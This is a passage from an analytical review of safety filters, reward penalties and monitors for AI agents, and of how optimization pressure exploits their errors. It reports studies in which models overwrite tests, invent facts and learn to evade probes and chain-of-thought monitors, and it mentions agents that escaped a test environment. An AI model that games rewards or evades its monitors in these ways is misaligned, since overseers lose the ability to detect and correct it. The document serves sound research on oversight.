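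At $N=256$, 1.6% of the returned answers were unsafe because no safe answer had passed the filter. Most of the other unsafe answers were returned because the reward model scored them higher than a safe answer that had also passed. When Wachi and colleagues ranked the same answers with a different reward model and left the filter unchanged, the unsafe share fell to 6.8%.

A filter's misses therefore do the most damage when the task reward favors violations, as it does in the pharmacy and sometimes in the Jiminy Cricket games. An operator who measured only the filter's accuracy would have noticed no difference between the two reward models.

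Wachi and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't depend on $N$. Let $\kappa$ be the unsafe share among answers that pass, and let $C$ measure how strongly the final choice concentrates on some of those answers, with $C=1$ for a random pick. Then the unsafe share of the final choices is at most

$$\kappa + \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

If 1% of the passing answers are unsafe and $C=2$, the limit is about 11%. This is a worst case, and concentrating less isn't always safer. With the second reward model, a method that limits concentration returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest score.

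The theory covers answers drawn independently and filtered once. Wachi and colleagues suspect that systems that use earlier scores to adjust their search could make the problem worse, but they haven't tested this. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the related case without a safety filter and derives conditions under which selecting ever more strongly by an imperfect reward must eventually make the true results worse.

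### A filter that the agent trains with

A filter can also create pressure during training. Suppose the back-room agent continues to learn from the task reward with the mask on. It borrows with probability 0.09 and leaves with probability 0.91, so its average value is 0.91. The first policy-gradient update raises the score for borrowing by

$$0.09 \times (10 - 0.91) \approx 0.83$$

This is about seven times the 0.12 it gained in the first update with the penalty. The mask has removed the agent's favorite action, so the agent tries borrowing more often, and borrowing is now the only action that earns any reward. In this example, the agent reaches the miss faster when trained under a filter than with a penalty.

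Langlois and Everitt showed that some learning rules ignore overrides, but an agent using such a rule can still learn from actions the filter misses, because the filter doesn't override them. Even with Q-learning, the agent learns that borrowing earns 10 and values the back room accordingly. Similarly, the Road Runner agent found ways to die that its first blocker missed.

An agent that gets its filter only after training can't learn to exploit the filter's errors, but its developer can still put optimization pressure on the norm model by selecting agents for reward, as training would. If the developer tries fifty agents behind the same filter and deploys the one that earns the most reward, that agent may have come out ahead because it happens to commit violations the filter misses.

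### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

The best-known measurements of optimization pressure come from reward models rather than norm models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which predates most of today's training methods, compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n selection. Best-of-n draws $n$ answers from a fixed model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Like a filter, it changes the output without changing the policy.

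To measure the damage, the researchers needed to know the true quality of very many answers, and human ratings would have cost too much. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

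In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL between the original and optimized policies, these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the cost per nat above. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the gain from optimizing and $\beta$ the loss from exploiting the proxy's errors. Further optimization starts to do harm where the slope is zero, which is at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning.

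Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ (about 6 nats). It still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000 answers per prompt (about 10 nats). Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score fell less steeply. Increasing the size of the optimized language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed where the gold score peaked.

The two methods moved the policy by very different amounts, measured in KL divergence. Best-of-n moves it by roughly $\ln n$, so each further nat requires almost three times as many answers. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the last step produced, and the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Compute therefore soon limits best-of-n, while reinforcement learning can continue for as long as the developers let it.

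This doesn't mean reinforcement learning exploits errors more at every stage. At the same KL, it had improved the answers less than best-of-n had, and damaged them less too. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at the same proxy score, the results looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. They concluded that KL is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize. The $-\ln Z$ result needs the same caution, because it bounds what a mask can do but doesn't rank a mask against a penalty at equal distance.

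Adding a penalty to the reward for each nat of KL divergence didn't help much either. It raised the proxy score at a given KL without raising the gold score, so its effect was similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might give a different result.

#### What later work changed

Gao and colleagues computed the KL for best-of-n with a standard formula, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula gives only an upper bound. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. The true KL can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many answers are drawn, while the formula's value grows without limit as $n$ increases.

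The formula is nearly right when each individual answer is very unlikely, which is usually true of long texts, so the correction probably changes the 2022 curves very little. The correction matters more for agents that pick from a short list of actions, like those in most experiments with norm models.

Gao and colleagues also found that more training data made the proxies harder to exploit, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the permitted KL, the largest achievable improvement grows roughly as

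$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, the data can't support any further gain from moving the policy, and the developer risks optimizing the reward model's errors instead. The proof assumes that true rewards are normally distributed and that the comparisons don't depend on the question the system will later face.

They tested how the improvement depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. When the labels had no noise, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. With noisy labels the fit was slightly worse, and for the smallest proxy a plain $\ln M$ fit about equally well.

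More data therefore helps slowly. The largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many as the smallest, but the square root of $\ln M$ is only 1.4 times as large. If norm models behave similarly, collecting more moral judgments would allow only a little more optimization before the errors dominate. The experiment used best-of-n and reweighted samples from a fixed model, so it doesn't confirm the formula for a policy in training.

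### Monitors in the training reward

For language models, the most detailed evidence on optimization pressure during training comes from Wong, Engels and Nanda's *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its designers compute that reward. A monitor, which serves as the norm model, checks for reward hacking during training.

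Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, was trained on three tasks, each with an easy way to misbehave. The model discovered all three during ordinary training, without any hints.

| Task | What earns reward | The misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Passing the tests | Overwriting the tests |
| Answering patients | Agreeing with a physician, or, for half the reward, with the patient's wrong guess | Going along with the wrong guess |
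| Writing short biographies | Many facts, true facts and good writing | Inventing facts |

One type of monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The other was a larger language model that judged the model's answers. Wong and colleagues set most monitors to flag about 5% of honest answers and ran each setup ten times, changing the order of the training data.

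On the coding task, most runs with a plain penalty for flagged answers still ended in misconduct, and the model had learned to produce answers that the monitor didn't flag. For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

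The random errors had no pattern for the model to learn. If a norm model misses a random tenth of thefts, an agent that steals is still penalized nine times out of ten. If it instead misses thefts worded as "borrow", the agent can avoid the penalty altogether by using that word. The pattern of a norm model's errors may therefore matter more in training than their number.

#### More signal, less misconduct, more evasion

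Wong and colleagues then varied how much the model could learn from the monitor by changing the size of the penalty and the monitor's threshold. They also compared a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, a fixed penalty for flagged answers, and screening, which drops flagged answers from training without penalizing them.

To measure the monitor's influence, they divided the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 training steps. The larger this ratio, the fewer runs ended in misconduct (a correlation of −0.65). Small or infrequent penalties had no effect, because the model could still gain more reward from misconduct than it lost in penalties, as the pharmacy agent could with $\lambda=3$.

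But a larger ratio also went with more evasion of the probes, although this correlation was weaker, at 0.24. With the proportional penalty at its highest weight, 40% of runs broke down completely, and the model gave only wrong answers while lowering its probe score. Such a model is useless for the task, but its monitor would show no problem.

Screening resembles a hard mask during training, because the learner gets no feedback on flagged answers. With probes, it prevented the model from changing its activations to evade the monitor. But misconduct that the probe had missed from the start still earned reward, so the model could learn it. Screening brought no benefit with judges.

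Evasion can develop even when the monitor seems to work, so a developer who counts only misconduct can miss it. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples from three earlier runs of the same task. It suppressed misconduct in new runs too, but the model's activations still shifted about as far from what the probe could detect as they had with the weaker probe.

Judges that performed about equally well before training also differed in how much accuracy they lost once the model trained against them. The more capable ones lost less, though the researchers compared only four. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three others, so the model had learned something that also worked on judges it hadn't trained against.

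#### Better designs

Wong and colleagues found that easier coding problems reduced misconduct even without a monitor. All unmonitored runs on the hard problems ended in misconduct, compared with 60% on the easy ones. A model has less to gain from cheating when it can earn reward honestly. In the errand, raising the reward for queueing from 6 to 11 would likewise keep the agent out of the back room, however the norm model rates borrowing.

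For the other two tasks, they combined several changes. They used easier problems and lower flagging thresholds, so that the monitors caught more misconduct but also raised more false alarms. They also used a more capable judge, and screening instead of penalties for the probes. The table shows how much the rate of misconduct fell compared with training without a monitor.

| Task | Improved probe | Improved judge |
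|---|---|---|
| Answering patients | 22.4 points | 23.2 points |
| Writing biographies | 9 points | 86.2 points |

With patients, both monitors reduced misconduct to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss in performance. With biographies, the judge eliminated invented facts, but the probe barely helped. The probe had caught 68% of the invented facts in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned.

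The conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that the improved designs cut misconduct across runs from 70–100% to 0%. The newer full text claims only that some of the designs return misconduct to its level before training, which fits the weak result for the biography probe. The experiments also used only one small model. The researchers already knew about the loopholes, so they could check the monitors against true labels, which someone using a norm model usually doesn't have.

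Wong and colleagues used their monitors only during training, so they didn't compare a penalty with a filter. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding an agent for passing a monitor of its written reasoning helped at first but later produced misconduct that the monitor missed. When they used the monitor only to reject finished solutions, the rate of accepted misconduct stayed low.

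## Can a penalty and a filter be combined without losing the independent check?

A penalty and a filter can compensate for each other's weaknesses. The penalty trains the agent to attempt fewer violations, so the filter rarely has to interrupt an errand. The filter stops attempts that remain, including any that return when later training weakens the norm. If the penalty cuts attempted thefts from 100 per thousand errands to 10, and the filter stops nine tenths of those, one theft per thousand errands gets through.

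This calculation assumes the filter is as good at catching the last ten thefts as it would have been at catching the first hundred. That assumption may be badly wrong if the same norm model supplies both the penalty and the filter.

### Shared and independent misses

Suppose norm model A misses 10% of thefts, and the agent would attempt 100 thefts without a penalty. A flags 90 of them, and training with A's penalty removes those. The remaining 10 are the ones A misses, so also using A as the filter stops none of them.

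A second norm model, B, also misses 10% of thefts. If its errors are independent of A's, it stops nine of the remaining ten. If it misses half of what A misses, it stops five. To judge how useful B will be, the operator needs to know its recall on the thefts that A misses, because its recall on ordinary test examples is 90% in both cases.

For two norm models with the same miss rate $m$, that depends on the correlation $\varphi$ between their misses:

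$$P(\text{B misses}\mid\text{A misses}) = m + \varphi\,(1-m)$$

With $m=0.1$, a correlation of 0.44 is enough for B to miss half of A's misses.

So far, training has only removed the thefts that A flags. It can also replace them with thefts that A doesn't flag, as when the pharmacy agent learned to borrow. The table gives the thefts attempted, stopped and carried out per thousand errands in both cases.

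| Penalty | Filter | Training removes flagged thefts | Training replaces them with unflagged ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 attempted, 0 stopped, 10 carried out | 100 attempted, 0 stopped, 100 carried out |
| A | B, independent errors | 10 attempted, 9 stopped, 1 carried out | 100 attempted, 90 stopped, 10 carried out |
| A | B, misses half of A's misses | 10 attempted, 5 stopped, 5 carried out | 100 attempted, 50 stopped, 50 carried out |
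| A and B, independent errors | A and B | 1 attempted, 0 stopped, 1 carried out | 100 attempted, 0 stopped, 100 carried out |

The last column is an average over many kinds of miss. A real agent may settle on a single kind, such as "borrow the medicine", which B either always flags or never flags. If the errors are independent, B then has a 90% chance of stopping all hundred thefts and a 10% chance of stopping none.

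Using A twice still has some value. A policy that chooses at random, has forgotten part of its training, or has reached an unfamiliar scene will occasionally attempt a theft that A flags, and the filter can then block it. The Pong agents of Saunders and colleagues had a penalty and a filter from the same blocker and caused no catastrophes, but Pong's rule was so simple that the blocker was unlikely to miss violations. Correction penalties also use one model for both the penalty and the filter, so they don't help against the violations that model misses either.

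*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a review of work on norm-following agents, observes that methods based on modified rewards rely on an implicit assumption that agents will pursue compliance in good faith. This assumption fits the case in the table's third column but leaves out the case in the fourth.

B also has to stay out of training. An agent that learns with B's filter on can find the thefts that both models miss, which leads to the outcome in the last row. But an agent that gets B only after training hasn't planned around it, so the agent that learned to borrow fails its errand. The penalty from A limits these failures, because the agent already plans around everything A flags. The only errands that fail are those that depend on something A misses and those that B interrupts by false alarm.

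### What makes errors independent

Two norm models are more likely to err differently if they learned from different data, have different architectures, or see different inputs.

Shared training data is easy to overlook. Delphi and the norm model in Jiminy Cricket came from different teams and started from different language models. But Hendrycks and colleagues trained the Jiminy Cricket model on ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments that is also part of Delphi's training data. If the people who labeled ETHICS misjudged some kind of theft, both models may have learned the mistake.

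If a norm model misses a violation because its input lacks the relevant information, a different input can fix this. A model that reads only the command can't distinguish borrowing from theft, but one that reads the pharmacy's stock records the next day can. A filter can't use those records because it runs before the agent acts, but it could check whether the agent has paid.

Most recent measurements of overlapping errors concern language models used as judges, not norm classifiers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

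The errors of two judges correlated at 0.39 on average. Kohli converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes for $k$ judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\varphi}$$

The nine judges together were worth 2.2 independent votes, and at this correlation, adding more judges could not raise that above 2.6. Differences in item difficulty explained only a small part of the overlap. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

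If norm models with a 10% miss rate overlapped this much, B would stop 55% of the thefts that A misses. That share would depend heavily on the choice of B, since the correlation between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. B would stop about 76% of those thefts at the lowest correlation and about 36% at the highest. These are rough guesses, because the judges were doing a different task and were wrong about a third of the time.

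Getting the second model from another company may not help much, and the evidence conflicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped substantially more between models with the same developer or base architecture. It also found more overlap between accurate models, so an operator who replaces both norm models with better ones may lose some independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate unknown quantities and found that models of the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others. The correlation between different models was 0.59, at which thirty estimates carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

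Using a different kind of judge doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with judges of another type, called decision models. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't separate them. If the human labels are wrong or disputed, some of the measured overlap isn't the judges' fault.

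These studies measured errors on fixed test items. Training can increase the overlap in errors, as it did in Wong and colleagues' study, where the model learned evasions that also worked on judges it hadn't been trained against.

### A trader judged by its own recognizer

A stock market experiment shows what goes wrong when the norm model that guides an agent is also used to measure its behavior. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, David Byrd trained a trading agent in a simulated market. Spoofing, which is illegal in the United States, means placing orders with the intention of canceling them, so that other traders see demand that isn't there. It can't be identified from a single order, so Byrd trained a recognizer on sequences of 20 actions, using examples of spoofing from a trader he had programmed to spoof. On sequences held back from training, the recognizer he chose missed one of about 17,000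 spoofing examples and raised 36 false alarms.

An agent that simply maximized its profit discovered spoofing by itself. Byrd then used the recognizer's score $\Theta$, which runs from 0 to 1, in two separate agents. In one, it reduced the reward for closing a profitable position:

$$r' = r\,(1-\Theta)$$

In the filter-only version, the reward stayed the same, and the recognizer scored each candidate action together with the agent's recent history. The program then multiplied the action's value by $1-\Theta$ before the softmax. No agent had both the penalty and the filter.

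The table gives average results in dollars per simulated day. Order-book traders are programs that predict prices from other traders' visible orders, which makes them the victims of spoofing.

| Agent | Recognizer's score | Agent's profit | Order-book traders | Fastest order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed to trade honestly | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 | 1,985 |
| Programmed to spoof | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 | −14,827 |
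| Trained on profit alone | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 |
| Recognizer in the reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 | −10,882 |
| Recognizer in action choice | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 | −12,070 |

Both methods lowered the score by about 90% or more, and the filter did slightly better than the changed reward on score and profit. Byrd concludes that the guided agents earned well without learning to spoof.

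However, he explicitly equates spoofing with a high recognizer score, so a low score could also mean that the agents had found a kind of spoofing the recognizer misses. The other columns give some reason to suspect this. The order-book traders lost about fifty times as much alongside the guided agents as alongside the honest one. The fastest of them normally made money, but it lost almost as much to the guided agents as to the programmed spoofer.

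Another possible explanation is that the guided agents profited legally from buy orders slightly below the current price, which they could place but the honest agent never did. A second recognizer, trained on other spoofing strategies and kept out of both the reward and the action choice, could have helped decide between the two explanations.

Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can inhibit only behavior that the recognizer detects, and recommends guiding agents with an ensemble of detectors. An ensemble should miss less, but if every detector in it guides the agent, none is left for an independent check of the result.

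### Changing what the agent proposes

*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* moved the norm model to an earlier point, the small language model that suggests commands to a game-playing agent. Delphi was too large to run at every step. Ammanabrolu and colleagues therefore used it once, on the records of human and computer play from which the suggestion model learned. They multiplied each example's training loss by

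$$1 - P(\text{bad}\mid \text{scene},\text{command})$$

A command that Delphi rated 90% likely to be bad therefore counted a tenth as much as one it rated harmless. The agent started learning to win the game only after this training. When the researchers reversed the weighting to favor bad commands, harm rose from 1.26 to 2.20 per episode, so Delphi's ratings evidently affected how much harm the agent did.

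This puts less optimization pressure on Delphi than a penalty would. The suggestion model imitates recorded commands and receives no game reward, so nothing pushes it towards harmful commands that Delphi misses. But the agent chooses among the suggestions to earn reward, so it can still favor harmful ones that Delphi missed.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that their agent did 25% less harm than the policy-shaping agent of Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a norm filter. That figure compares harm divided by the share of the game completed (0.33 against 0.44). Harm per episode was only 15% lower. It was 42% lower than for a policy-shaping agent whose suggestion model had learned from the same records. But the policy-shaping agents used a smaller norm model than Delphi, so the agents differed in the quality of their norm judgments as well as in where those judgments were applied. Ammanabrolu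 and colleagues didn't test Delphi as a filter over an ordinary suggestion model, which would have separated the two effects.

Adding a filter based on a smaller Delphi didn't make this agent any less harmful, perhaps partly because the filter missed the same harmful actions as the penalty. The smaller Delphi may also just have been inaccurate.

Later designs may have the same problem. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes EvolutionaryAgent, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to make language model agents follow social norms. A "social observer" evaluates the agents with questionnaires. If the algorithm selects agents by those evaluations, it may favor the ones that answer well over the ones that behave well.

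### Should developers reserve a classifier?

Developers who have two good norm models must decide whether to train on both. In the table of thefts, if training only removes flagged thefts and the models' errors are independent, one theft gets through whether B is added to the penalty or used only as the filter. An operator who reserved B for the filter sees nine blocked attempts and, knowing that B catches 90%, can estimate that about one more succeeded. An operator who trained on both models sees no blocked attempts and so cannot estimate how many succeeded. If training instead replaces flagged thefts with unflagged ones, the second operator still sees no blocked attempts, although the agent steals a hundred times.

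OpenAI follows a version of this approach for its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. In September 2026 the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for the documentation it thinks developers should need before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders not see the chain of thought, so that models don't learn to evade monitors that read it. They also recommend tuning the graders to penalize models that try to hack their test environments. The reward can therefore punish misconduct visible in a model's actions, while the monitor can read the chain of thought that the graders don't see. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, and they are one developer's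 stated practice, not evidence that it works.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several layers. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that probes examine the model's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read full transcripts. OpenAI tested the new system by replaying a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the incident, and the recorded agents could not adapt to the new monitors.

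OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues that several layers of protection reduce dependence on any one of them. The benefit is smaller when the layers miss the same cases. Giving them different inputs should help, but two layers built on similar language models may still make the same mistakes.

The argument for training on the reserved classifier, B, is that it finds real faults. If B keeps blocking an agent that borrows medicine, the developer knows that the policy steals. Training on B's verdicts could remove the habit, whereas reserving B only blocks the thefts it catches. Suppose that errors are independent and the policy doesn't learn to evade the classifiers. Without its filter, the policy would then attempt ten thefts if the developer had reserved B, but only one if the developer had added B to the penalty. This difference matters most when others can run the policy without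 the filter. Training on a monitor also doesn't always ruin it, as some of the improved monitors of Wong and colleagues held up.

A small amount of training on a reserved signal may also do little harm. OpenAI accidentally let graders see the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models. It looked for damage to its ability to monitor those models and found little cause for alarm, though it still aims to avoid such grading. Redwood Research mostly agrees with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. However, a limited accident is weak evidence about the effects of deliberate, sustained training.

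Withholding a signal from the graders doesn't fully protect it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over what their chains of thought contain. Better base models can also do more without writing their reasoning down. Measures of these two abilities are imperfect stand-ins for how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI expects chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. Developers therefore have to keep testing a reserved monitor even if no grader uses it.

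A compromise is to use B to find faults but keep its outputs out of the reward. When B blocks borrowing, people can check the cases, label them and add them to A's training data, much as Delphi's developers did with corrected queries. The penalty then covers borrowing too. But B still determines which cases people check, so after many rounds A will have learned much of what B can detect. The remaining thefts will increasingly be ones that both models miss.

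The developer could then train on B as well and reserve a new model, C, in its place. C would have to catch what A and B both miss, and Kohli's results suggest that such models are hard to find. Among his nine judges, the last four together added only about a fifth of an independent vote.
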